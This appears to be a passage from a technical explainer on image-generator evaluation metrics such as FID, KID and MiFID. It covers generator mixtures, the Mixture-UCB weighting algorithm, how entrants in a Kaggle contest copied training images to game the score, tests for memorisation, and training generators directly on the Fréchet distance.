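Rezaei and colleagues computed these FIDs on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, instead of the usual Inception-v3. DINOv2 features give much larger distances. For the same five generators, *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) reports FIDs between 2.04 and 34.70 on Inception features, while *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports Fréchet distances between 226.72 and 514.16 on DINOv2 features. The mixture's 15-point lead is a reduction of about 8% on DINOv2 features, and its size on Inception features is unknown.

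### Why the scores are convex in the weights

Rezaei and colleagues chose the weights to minimise KID, which is easier to optimise than FID. For each image, one can list the products of up to three feature values that KID compares, suitably scaled, and average these lists over a set. KID is then the squared distance between the average list for the generated images and the average list for the real ones. A mixture's average list is the weighted average of its generators' lists, so for weights wᵢ:

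KID = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼKᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ + constant

Here Kᵢⱼ is the average similarity between an image from generator i and one from generator j, and rᵢ is the average similarity between an image from generator i and a real one. The double sum is a squared length, so it is never negative. This makes the function convex (bowl-shaped), and standard software can find its minimum quickly. The same is true for other kernels, including the Gaussian kernel that Rezaei and colleagues seem to have used, since they report setting its bandwidth.

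With two generators and a weight of w on the first, the formula becomes:

KID of the mixture = wA + (1 − w)B − w(1 − w)C

A and B are the two generators' KIDs against the real data, and C is the KID between the generators themselves. Some mixture has a lower KID than either generator whenever A and B differ by less than C. Rezaei and colleagues found such a case with four generators of bedroom pictures. The best weights were 51% StyleGAN, 49% iDDPM and 0% for the other two. Multiplied by 100, the KIDs were 1.559 for StyleGAN, 1.513 for iDDPM and 1.369 for the mixture. On the same scale, the formula gives C ≈ 0.67, far more than the difference of 0.046 between A and B.

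For FID, Rezaei and colleagues state that the score is convex but do not prove it. A short argument with one feature shows why it is. Let the generated feature have mean m and standard deviation s, and the real one r and t. Multiplying out the Fréchet distance gives:

FD = (m² + s²) − 2mr + r² + t² − 2st

The term m² + s² is the average squared value of the generated feature. In a mixture, both this average and m are weighted averages of the generators' values, so every term except −2st changes linearly with the weights. A mixture's standard deviation is always at least the weighted average of its generators' standard deviations, so −2st is convex in the weights, and so is FD. The matrix square root has the same property, so the argument extends to 2,048 features.

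Convexity guarantees only that a mixture scores no worse than the weighted average of its generators' scores. For the five face generators, that average is about 197 if the paper lists the weights in the same order as the generators. The mixture scored 170.11, better than even the best single generator, which convexity does not guarantee.

### Finding the weights with few samples

Generating images costs money, so Rezaei and colleagues also wanted to find good weights without drawing many images from poor generators. They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their algorithm, Mixture-UCB, works as follows:

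1. Draw one image from each generator.
2. Estimate the quadratic formula from all the images drawn so far.
3. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each generator's contribution. The allowance is larger for generators with fewer samples, so the algorithm continues to try them.
4. Find the weights that minimise the result, pick a generator at random with those weights, draw an image and return to step 2.

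A faster version skips the full minimisation and draws from whichever generator would lower the estimated loss most steeply.

For the slower version, Rezaei and colleagues prove that the expected loss after T images exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times √(m log T / T), where m is the number of generators. The guarantee covers KID and other quadratic scores but not FID. The bound is also loose, since it can be as high as 2.4 with five generators, 8,000 images and a kernel with values from 0 to 1, while the KIDs in the face experiment were mostly around 0.014.

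In that experiment, the two versions reached KIDs of 1.34 and 1.33 (multiplied by 100). The best single generator had a KID of 1.36, and weights computed in advance from 10,000 images per generator gave 1.27. Learning the weights along the way therefore lost most of the improvement that the precomputed weights gave.

In *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026) found that removing the uncertainty allowance made the search faster. In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm without this allowance may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. Here the best answer is usually a mixture, so minimising the score tends to keep several generators in use. Their method also handles FID directly, by calculating the mean and covariance of each candidate mixture from those of its generators. *DAK-UCB* (2026) extends the choice of weights to generators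 that take prompts and lets the weights vary by prompt.

### Mixtures trained together and mixtures that depend on the input

Mixtures had improved the Inception Score several years earlier. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) introduced MIX+DCGAN, which combined five copies of DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with five discriminators, the networks that try to tell generated images from real ones. They learned the mixture weights during training and penalized weights that were far from equal, because otherwise some of the generators fell out of use.

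| Generator | Inception Score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Best single DCGAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN with five times the parameters | 7.34 |
| MIX+DCGAN, five generators | 7.72 |
| Real images | 11.24 |

The larger DCGAN is the important control because five networks have more capacity than one. Arora and colleagues tuned it over 27 combinations of settings, and it still scored below the mixture.

The entropy identity ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x) shows how mixing can raise the score. In a mixture, H(y|x) is the weighted average of the generators' values, but H(y) can be higher than their average if the generators produce different classes, as in the earlier mixture of clear dogs and trucks. Arora and colleagues do not report separate scores for the five generators, so greater variety between classes may explain only part of the gain, and training together could also have improved each generator.

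*Competitive Training of Mixtures of Independent Deep Generative Models* (2018) gives a clearer test of whether a mixture improves when its generators cover different parts of the data. Several VAEs trained on CelebA portraits, each specialising in a different group of images, got an FID of 64.55. A mixture with the same architecture but no specialisation got 71.90. A single larger VAE got 67.06, so the mixture beat it only when its VAEs specialised.

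In *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models*, Gong, He and Zhang (2026) studied generators that receive an input, such as a class name or a picture with its centre missing. Their method picks one generator for each output and does not blend images, despite the word "averaging" in the title. They fitted either one set of weights for all inputs or a small neural network that chooses weights for each input. The FIDs below are comparable only within a column, because the very low values probably come from feature networks other than Inception-v3.

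| Method | MNIST digits | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10, filling in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single generator | 0.018 | 13.021 | 1.291 |
| Equal weights | 0.011 | 17.889 | 1.351 |
| Fitted weights, same for all inputs | 0.016 | 11.802 | 1.323 |
| Fitted weights, chosen for each input | 0.004 | 11.747 | 1.128 |

On ImageNet-100, equal weights gave a much worse score than the best generator's, while fitted weights improved it by about 9%. Choosing weights for each input helped most on the digits, where the three generators had been trained on different proportions of the ten classes, as we would expect if the gain came from each generator's strengths. Gong and colleagues also fit the weights by comparing generated and real images separately for each input, so errors on one digit cannot offset errors on another, though errors on the same digit can still offset each other.

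### Better coverage or cancelling errors

FID can fall to zero when two wrong generators are mixed. Suppose a feature of the real data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One generator produces a bell curve with mean −0.8 and variance 0.36, and the other has mean 0.8 and the same variance. Each has a standard deviation of 0.6, so its Fréchet distance from the real data is:

0.8² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80

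An equal mixture has mean 0. Its variance is the average variance within the generators plus the variance between their means, or 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Both statistics match the real data, so the Fréchet distance is 0. But the mixture has the wrong shape, with two humps. Its density is 31% too low at 0, where real values are most common, and 18% too high at −0.8 and 0.8.

The mixture is closer to the data than any single generator is. Its curve overlaps the real one by 88%, compared with 57% for each generator. But a Fréchet distance of 0 makes the mixture look closer than it is.

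The two effects separate completely in the earlier dataset, where the real feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each arrow in the table goes from the value for either generator alone to the value for an equal mixture of the two.

| Generators | Fréchet distance | True Wasserstein-2 distance, squared | Average distance to nearest real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always gives −1, the other +1 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
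| One gives −1.41 or 0, the other 0 or 1.41 | 0.59 → 0 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.71 → 0.71 |

In the top row, each generator produces half of the real data perfectly, and the mixture is identical to the data. In the bottom row, neither generator ever produces a real value. Mixing them gives a perfect Fréchet distance but brings the distribution no closer to the data. (This mixture is the same distribution as the stretched pair averages that also matched the mean and covariance.)

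### Checks that distinguish the two

The last column of the table suggests checking FID against a score that is computed for each generated image separately and then averaged. For a mixture, such a score is the weighted average of its generators' scores, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If FID improves greatly while the images remain far from any real ones, cancellation is a likely reason. Vashist and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real neighbour, and report the reverse distance separately to measure coverage.

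Checking samples one at a time would not reveal the two-humped mixture, because each value could plausibly come from the real bell curve. Comparing higher moments would, since the average fourth power is 3 for the real data and 2.18 for the mixture. KID with its usual cubic kernel would not detect this difference, just as it did not detect the stretched pair averages.

Separate scores for fidelity and coverage are useful but can fail. In the two-pentagon example of Vashist and colleagues, precision and recall are both a perfect 1, although the two sets of points visibly differ. To compute these scores, one draws a ball around each point and counts a point from the other set as a match if it falls inside. When the points are far apart, the balls are large, so even points far from the data count as matches.

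Rezaei and colleagues report such scores for their face generators. Their coverage score is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.776 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.691 |
| Efficient-VDVAE | 0.854 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| InsGen | 0.760 | 0.281 | 0.692 |
| StyleNAT | 0.834 | 0.478 | 0.775 |
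| Mixture, weights computed in advance | 0.818 | 0.570 | 0.765 |
| Mixture, faster Mixture-UCB | 0.827 | 0.573 | 0.787 |

The weighted average of the five precision values is 0.819, almost exactly the precision of the mixture with precomputed weights. That mixture's recall is well above that of every single generator, which suggests that it covers the real faces better. But recall uses balls around the generated images, and these may grow when a fixed number of images spreads over a wider area. The coverage score avoids this problem by using balls around real images, but it gives weaker evidence of improvement, since one mixture scored slightly above the best single generator and the other slightly below it.

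The bedroom experiment is also ambiguous. The mixture had lower recall than iDDPM alone (0.589 versus 0.641), and its coverage score rose only from 0.825 to 0.833, yet its Fréchet distance improved from 154.7 to 149.8. Better coverage probably explains some of the gain in both experiments, but these scores cannot rule out cancellation. If KID used a Gaussian kernel, its improvement is stronger evidence against it, because that kernel is sensitive to differences in every moment.

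### Reference data in several places

The reference images can also be a mixture. In federated learning, for example, each participant's photographs stay on that person's phone, so nobody can pool them to calculate one FID. An obvious substitute is to average the FIDs calculated on each phone. Wang, Farnia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Distributed Evaluation of Generative Models*, show that averaging can change which generator scores best.

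Suppose, using the numbers from the two-humped example, that one phone's data have mean −0.8 and variance 0.36, and the other's have mean 0.8 and the same variance. The pooled data then have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Generator | Average of the two FDs | FD against pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean 0, variance 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The generator with variance 1 matches the pooled mean and covariance but appears too varied on each phone, so the averaged score ranks the less varied generator first.

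Wang and colleagues used images to show that the average of participants' individual FIDs can differ greatly from the FID against their pooled data. They simulated six participants, each with a narrow range of faces, and compared two versions of a face generator, one with much more variety than the other. Each participant's FIDs for the two versions differed by less than 1, and the averages were 195.04 and 195.37. Against the pooled images, the FIDs were 100.49 and 190.93. Wang and colleagues also prove that two generators can get identical FIDs from every participant and still have different pooled FIDs, so no method of combining the individual scores can always recover the pooled result.

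Averaging KID over several reference sets preserves the pooled ranking of generators. KID is a squared distance between average lists, so its average over the sets equals the pooled KID plus a constant. That constant depends only on how much the reference sets differ from one another, so it is the same for every generator.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 participants with 100 images each, then induced mode collapse by switching a generator's training data to a single image partway through training. The pooled FID, pooled KID and averaged KID all worsened suddenly, but the averaged FID did not reveal the collapse.

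## Copied and blended training images in an FID contest

In 2019, Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, offered prize money for low scores on a version of FID, and many entrants submitted copied or lightly altered training images. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers designed the contest and what they found in the entrants' code.

### The contest and its score

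Entrants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and had to write a program that learned from them to generate 10,000 dog pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The programs ran on Kaggle's machines for at most nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, so entrants couldn't download extra photographs or a pretrained generator.

Over two months, 924 teams made more than 11,192 submissions. (*Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), an earlier abstract by the organisers, says over 37,000.) Each submission immediately received a public score. At the end, each team chose two submissions and was ranked by the better of the two private scores. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

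The organisers expected entrants to copy the training images, because 10,000 of them have nearly the same feature mean and covariance as all 20,579. They therefore scored entries with Memorization-Informed FID, or MiFID, which adds a penalty for being too close to the training set. It uses the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The memorisation distance of an entry is:

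s = average over generated images of (1 − similarity to the most similar training image)

MiFID is the FID divided by the distance s if s is below a chosen threshold, and the ordinary FID otherwise. A set of near-copies with an s of 0.05 and an FID of 10 would get a MiFID of 200.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty should also apply to many blends. Suppose two training images of dogs have feature vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.5. Their average has a similarity of √0.75, or 0.87, to each of them, which is a distance of only 0.13. If a blended picture had these averaged features and the threshold were above 0.13, MiFID would multiply the FID by about 7.5. The k-means averages of digits got high Parzen scores because they were close to real images, which would count against them under MiFID.

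Since s is an average over the whole entry, a few copies among thousands of new images hardly change it. Even an entry that is half copies could avoid the penalty if its other images were far enough from the training set.

The public score used Inception-v3 features. For the private score, Bai and colleagues switched to NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, partly so that entrants could not tune their programs to the network that ranked them. They also wanted a network that clearly separated copies from new images. They compared networks on a subset of entries and chose the one with the largest "memorization margin", the sum of squared differences between the entries' distances and the best-fitting threshold. That threshold is the mean distance, so the margin measures how widely the distances spread, whether or not the spread separates cheats from honest entries. The two groups did form distinct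 peaks with both networks, and the NASNet distances covered about twice the range of the Inception-v3 distances.

Bai and colleagues set the final threshold after the contest closed, when they could see the submissions. They then had two weeks to rescore the entries and remove those that broke the rules.

### Four ways to copy

To check the penalty, Bai and colleagues read the code of the 1,000 highest-ranked submissions. The simplest way to cheat was to crop, morph or blend training images, or add noise to them, and submit the results. This kind of cheating was the easiest to identify, and MiFID generally filtered it out.

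Other entrants trained a network to map each of thousands of numbered inputs to a specific training image. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the number as the input and the photograph as the target. Someone reading the code could easily recognise this method because the program was not structured as a GAN.

Entrants could get around the penalty by passing training images through an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it. The slight loss of detail could move the copies far enough from the originals to avoid the penalty. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a legitimate generator if its decoder receives random codes, but some entrants gave it the codes of training images, so it reconstructed those images. A reader has to find where the codes come from to tell the two uses apart.

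The most elaborate method was a "memorization GAN". An ordinary GAN trains its generator and discriminator in alternation. The entrant instead trained the discriminator first, using only training images, until it could recognise whether an image belonged to the training set. The entrant then froze the discriminator and trained the generator to produce images that it would classify as training images, with a separate input for each one in the set. These programs looked like GANs and scored among the best entries. The organisers banned them after a long debate.

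Bai and colleagues do not say what share of each kind the penalty caught. They report some overlap between honest and dishonest entries, so they let entrants appeal penalties, and they read entrants' code to find copies the penalty had missed. They estimate that MiFID made this review about five times faster. They aimed to clear dishonest entries from the top 100 places, which also earned Kaggle awards.

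As a group, the copying entries had lower FIDs than the honest ones with both networks. Bai and colleagues do not give separate figures for blended images, so we can't tell from the contest how blends of two photographs compare with unblended held-out photographs. They published the images from 1,675 final submissions and their labels for the top 1,000, so other researchers could measure this.

### Did the honest entries copy too?

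Among 500 legitimate entries, FID and memorisation distance were correlated above 0.95 on both leaderboards. Entries with better FIDs produced images closer to the training set. Many of them used variants of well-known GANs, and Bai and colleagues conclude that unintentional memorisation is a serious and possibly widespread problem.

They also explain how FID and memorisation distance could fall together without any copying. A generator that has learned what dogs look like will produce images close to real dogs, including those in its training set, while a poor generator will produce smears far from any dog. Both measures also use the same features, so a fault that shifts those features is likely to affect both.

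Bai and colleagues reply that the correlation remained high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. But they also show samples from entries in this group and say that quality visibly declines down the ranking, so the innocent explanation could still apply within the top 100.

A better test uses real images that the generator never saw. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) defines a model as memorising if its samples are, on average, more similar to the training data than new real images are. It takes this definition from *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020). The 2020 paper's test measures the distance from each generated image and each held-out image to its nearest training image, then checks whether the generated images tend to be closer. Bai and colleagues give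 no comparable distances for held-out dogs.

But even a generator that has copied nothing can produce images closer to the training set than held-out images are. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They compared these with samples from a narrower bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7, generated without access to the training points. The data-copying test gave −9.8, and a score below about −1.6 is usually enough to report copying.

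Averages of two independent draws from the original curve would have almost the same distribution as those samples, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The test would therefore indicate copying for averages of points that nobody had used for training. Samples near the centre of a distribution are closer to real data in general, whether or not a generator trained on those data.

Majhi and Bagchi correct for this by pooling the training and held-out images, randomly reassigning the two labels many times, and recalculating the statistic each time. If the generator has not copied, the result with the true labels should be typical of the results with random labels. For the narrow bell curve, the p-value was 0.91, so there was no sign of copying. They then tested small image generators trained on CIFAR-10 or parts of it. Four reproduced training images in at least a fifth of their samples, and 24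 reproduced essentially none.

| Test | Copiers detected, of 4 | Others flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data-copying test | 4 | 10 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image, with relabelling | 4 | 7 |
| Count of near-duplicates, with relabelling | 4 | 0 |

The near-duplicate count includes only samples within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. When Majhi and Bagchi replaced just 10 of a generator's 500 samples with slightly noisy training images, the count detected them in all five trials.

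*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* found a similar problem in 2023. When it replaced the training set with a test set that the generators could not have copied, two published memorisation scores barely changed. The Fréchet distance to the training data is no more reliable for detecting copying. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) constructs two sets of samples that are almost the same distance from the training data but differ in how closely they follow individual training points.

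The contest's correlation is therefore weak evidence of copying. It would be as high if the honest entries differed only in the quality of their dog images. Counting near-duplicates among the published images, with held-out dog images as a control, would test for copying more directly.

### Ranks under a different network

The contest also shows how much the ranking depends on the network used to compute FID. Among the 500 legitimate entries, an entry's public and private ranks, which came from different networks, differed by 94.7 places on average. Shuffling the entries at random would give a difference of about 167. Only one entry was in the top five with both networks. The public and private FIDs agreed more closely across all 1,675 final submissions, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the legitimate entries were harder to separate.

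Bai and colleagues attribute this shift to the network. But the private score also used extra dog photographs as reference images, so the network may not account for the whole shift. They advise caution about papers that claim a new record with an FID less than 5% better than earlier ones.

### Copying as the score to beat

Kaggle could disqualify entries that copied training images. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2019) propose treating copying as a baseline instead. If a generator is no closer to the true distribution than the stored training images are, it has not shown that it can do anything more useful than store them.

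They compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with the training set itself:

| Metric | GAN | Stored training images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Using held-out images as the reference for FID doesn't solve the problem, because the stored images still win easily. Sampling error probably accounts for most of their FID of 5.63, since the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

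Gulrajani and colleagues also measured how few training images a generator could store and still beat a GAN. They trained the GAN on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images and expected it to produce around 100,000 or more visibly different pictures. A generator that stored 32 training images beat it on the Inception Score, and one that stored 1,024 beat it on FID.

They explain this by the number of samples a metric needs. A generator that stores 50,000 images will repeat itself, but a random sample of 224 outputs contains a repeat only about 39% of the time. A metric that gives an accurate estimate from so few samples cannot reliably distinguish the stored images from an endless supply of new ones. A metric that penalises copying has to use enough samples for repeats to affect the score.

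Their remedy is a neural network divergence. For each generator, the evaluator trains a new network, called a critic, to tell generated images from held-out real ones. The better the critic separates them, the worse the generator's score. In their version, the CNN divergence, the critic trains on about 25 million generated images, enough to learn individual stored images and recognise them when they recur. On the small ImageNet pictures, even a million stored images did not beat the GAN. With a smaller critic, which could learn less, 32,768 stored images were enough to beat it.

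The remedy has its own weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, Gulrajani and colleagues compared three kinds of generator with the stored training set, and lower scores are better:

| Source of images | CNN divergence |
|---|---|
| GAN | 12.97 |
| Stored training images | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16.17 |
| VAE | 18.11 |

Only the GAN beat copying, and it was trained on the same objective that the critic used. The metric may therefore favour GANs for reasons unrelated to how well they generalise. Small differences in how researchers build or train the critic could also change the scores, and a critic large enough to learn the generated images can learn a small test set too. To check the effect of the small test set, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against both 10,000 and 1.29 million held-out images, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. The researchers present the CNN divergence as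 a test case rather than a standard benchmark.

They also accept that copying is sometimes harmless. Researchers who train a generator to learn useful features or estimate an object's pose may not need new images, in which case the baseline does not apply.

### How few photographs FID requires

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues scored subsets of ImageNet's training photographs, which provide a similar control at full size. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These values are mostly sampling error, but a program that only stored the photographs and output them would get the same scores.

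The 10,000 photographs are less than 1% of the training set, and they have the same FID as LlamaGen-L, which generates images piece by piece. A set of 50,000 copied photographs, about 4% of the training set, scores better than every generator in the same paper's comparison except four that were trained to reduce a Fréchet distance directly. The generators had a slight advantage because Vashist and colleagues scored each one on 100,000 images.

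In another test, they kept the number of images at 50,000 and reduced the variety in two ways:

| Contents of the 50,000 images | FID |
|---|---|
| 50,000 different photographs, all 1,000 classes | 0.76 |
| 10,000 different photographs, five copies of each, all 1,000 classes | 3.47 |
| 50,000 different photographs, 500 classes | 7.80 |
| 50,000 different photographs, 100 classes | 35.46 |

The first score is slightly better than 0.85, probably because every class contributed equally. Removing four-fifths of the different photographs raised FID much less than removing half the classes. A generator could therefore produce only ten pictures of each breed of dog and still have an FID that looks respectable.

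Copying can also arise from ordinary training. For *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a sample as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With small training sets, nearly all the samples were copies. As the sets grew, FID improved, because the models were copying a larger and more varied collection.

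FID rose to a local peak just after the models stopped copying, when their samples were new but blurred. With still more data, the samples became sharper and FID fell again. Near the transition, a developer who used only FID could choose a model that copies training images instead of one that has started to produce new ones.

Copying training images can worsen FID. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a diffusion model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured FID during training. The score improved until the model began to replicate its training images, then gradually worsened, which the work attributes to a loss of variety. The model had already been producing varied, high-quality new images, so copying replaced good samples with a narrower set. In Pai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models near the transition produced blurry images when they did not copy.

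### Reporting copying beside FID

A generator's FID would be easier to interpret alongside the FID of stored training images, computed with the same reference set, code and number of images. If the generator's FID is no better, the score alone gives no evidence that the generator has learned more than a small collection of photographs.

The other is the share of the generator's own images that are copies, since a generator can score worse than the copying baseline without copying anything. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* recommends reporting this share. It found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 generators it tested, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet or on two large datasets of faces and bedrooms. Bai and colleagues would require papers to show generated images next to their nearest training images.

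Some researchers already check for copies. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) chose its embryo-image generators using both FID and a copy-detection network, because memorisation can make FID deceptively low. It checked 50 images for each model and setting. If 2% of a model's outputs were copies, a sample of that size would contain none 36% of the time. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary metric because of the same memorisation problem and reports a memorisation rate beside it. A software library from Lightning AI includes MiFID and lets users set the threshold, but Bai and colleagues intended MiFID for contests and do not recommend it as a general replacement for FID.

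Blended training images are harder to count than copies. The search in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* was not designed to find pictures that combine parts of several training images. Majhi and Bagchi's near-duplicate count would also miss most equal pixel blends. An equal blend of two typical neighbouring images lies halfway between them, but the count includes only samples within a quarter of that distance from a training image. A looser threshold would include the blends, but it would also include new images that are typical, which is why the older test flagged ten generators that had copied nothing.

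## Image sets and generators optimised for FID

Researchers have also lowered FID by optimising for it directly. They have selected which generated images to count, altered pixels and, more recently, trained generators on the Fréchet distance itself. Selecting images and altering pixels lowered FID with little or no improvement in the images. Training often improved the images too, but the generator with the lowest FID often did not produce the best-looking images.

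### Selecting images by their ImageNet classes

Inception-v3 computes its class scores directly from the features used for FID, by multiplying them by a fixed matrix and adding constants. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) therefore suspected that FID depends largely on which ImageNet classes the network detects, even in pictures of something else.

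"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" measures which parts of a picture affect FID most. It computes the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, adds one more face, and calculates how sensitive FID is to the network's activity at each of 64 positions in that picture. On average, the most sensitive areas were outside the face, where the network detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties. In cat pictures, the sensitive areas were more often on the animal, and ImageNet has several classes for cats but none for faces.

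Next, they left StyleGAN2 unchanged and selected from its generated faces so that each ImageNet class was the network's top prediction as often as in real photographs. In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 faces using the weights as probabilities. This is an extreme form of the mixture method, in which every image is a separate source with its own weight.

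To check the result, they also computed Fréchet distances with three other networks: ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which was trained without labels; and CLIP. The table shows how each distance changed relative to a random selection of faces.

| Network used for the distance | Matching the top class | Optimising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | −8.5% | −37.0% |
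| SwAV | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | −0.7% | −4.3% |

Optimising the weights lowered the FID from 5.30 to 1.78. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear difference in the images, although an improvement of that size should be obvious. Visibly flawed faces were about as common among the 10% of images with the largest weights as among the 10% with the smallest.

Seat belts and hats are part of the real data, so a set with the right share of them is a better match. The 4.3% fall in the CLIP distance is small but allows for some real improvement of this kind. A large improvement should have lowered the distance more, because CLIP learned from captions, which often mention clothing and objects.

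KID fell by 87.5%, although nobody had optimised it. A version of KID whose kernel is sensitive to every moment fell by 88.1%. Comparing more moments would reveal the problem with the stretched averages but not with the selected faces, because here the weakness is in the features.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 when the two had similar FIDs and similar variety on faces. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much higher. They think the discriminator led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like details of the training photographs more closely than the faces.

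### Altering pixels

Images that look like noise can have a very good FID. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. For each real ImageNet image, they started from random pixels and took 100 small steps to bring the pixels' Inception features closer to those of the real image. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave an FID of 9.94.

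These scores are not directly comparable with those of held-out photographs, because the noise images imitated the features of the reference images themselves, which would score exactly 0. These noise images approximate the features one image at a time, whereas Chen's matched only the mean and covariance of the reference set. A close enough image-by-image match would defeat any metric that compares Inception features, including KID, precision and recall.

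Alfarra and colleagues also did the reverse, changing real photographs imperceptibly while pushing their features as far as possible from their original values. With no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, the FID between the original and altered images was 7,929 for ImageNet and 473 for CIFAR-10. A generator that always produced the average CIFAR-10 feature vector would score about 190, the total feature variance estimated from Chen's results. The altered photographs therefore have features far outside the range of ordinary photographs.

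Their remedy, R-FID, replaces Inception-v3 with a version trained to resist such alterations. With R-FID, the 0.01 attack produced a distance of only 4.5 on ImageNet, but an attack three times as strong produced 264.6. R-FID and FID values are on different scales. Ordinary StyleGAN2 faces have an R-FID of 113.8 and an FID of 2.65. Alfarra and colleagues note that R-FID changes only the network, not the statistical comparison.

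### How FD-loss trains a generator on the Fréchet distance

Selecting or altering finished images does not produce a better generator. Training on FID might, because the Fréchet formula is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in each generated image would change the distance. But a generator usually learns from batches of 64 to 1,024 images, while a reliable FID needs tens of thousands. Calculating gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take more computing power than most researchers have.

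A single batch gives a very poor estimate of FID. Vashist and colleagues measured a sampling error on ImageNet of roughly 42,000 divided by the number of images, which would be about 41 for a batch of 1,024. By comparison, pMF-B, the generator that Yang and colleagues wanted to improve, had an FID of only 3.31. The error also favours reduced variety. With the total variance of 190 estimated for CIFAR-10, a batch of this size would score best if the spread of its features were about 11% too narrow.

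Yang and colleagues solve this by using many images to estimate the distance but only the current batch to calculate gradients. They call the method FD-loss and give two versions:

- **Queue.** The program stores the features of recent images, for example the last 50,000. At each step it adds 1,024 new ones, removes the oldest 1,024 and computes the distance for the whole queue. It treats the older features as constants.
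- **Running average.** The program stores only the average feature vector m and the average M of the products of pairs of features. At each step it replaces m with βm + (1 − β) times the new batch's average, and updates M in the same way. The covariance is then M − mmᵀ. They settled on β = 0.999.

They tested both on pMF-B, which generates images in one step. The last column below averages Fréchet distances over six networks, scaled so that held-out photographs score 1.

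| Images used for the statistics | FID | Six-network score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with FD-loss | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running average | 0.81 | 10.81 |

Training on single batches made the generator worse. In the longest queue, many features came from earlier versions of the generator and no longer represented its output. Training with that queue still improved FID, but the six-network score got worse.

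A single feature shows what the training does to each image. Let the feature have mean m and standard deviation s over N generated images, and r and t over real ones. The gradient of the Fréchet distance for an image with feature value x is:

(2/N) × [(m − r) + (1 − t/s)(x − m)]

Training moves x against the gradient. In the earlier example, the generated images have mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, and the real ones have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The bracket is 2 for an image at 3, 1 for an image at 6 and 0 for an image at 9. The first image moves down fastest and the last does not move, so the set spreads out as its mean falls. No image moves towards any particular photograph. Once m = r and s = t, the gradient is zero for every image, including any that are noise.

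*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses a related calculation to turn FID into a reward for individual images. An image gets a positive reward if making it slightly more common in the generator's output would lower the FID, so its reward changes as the generator changes.

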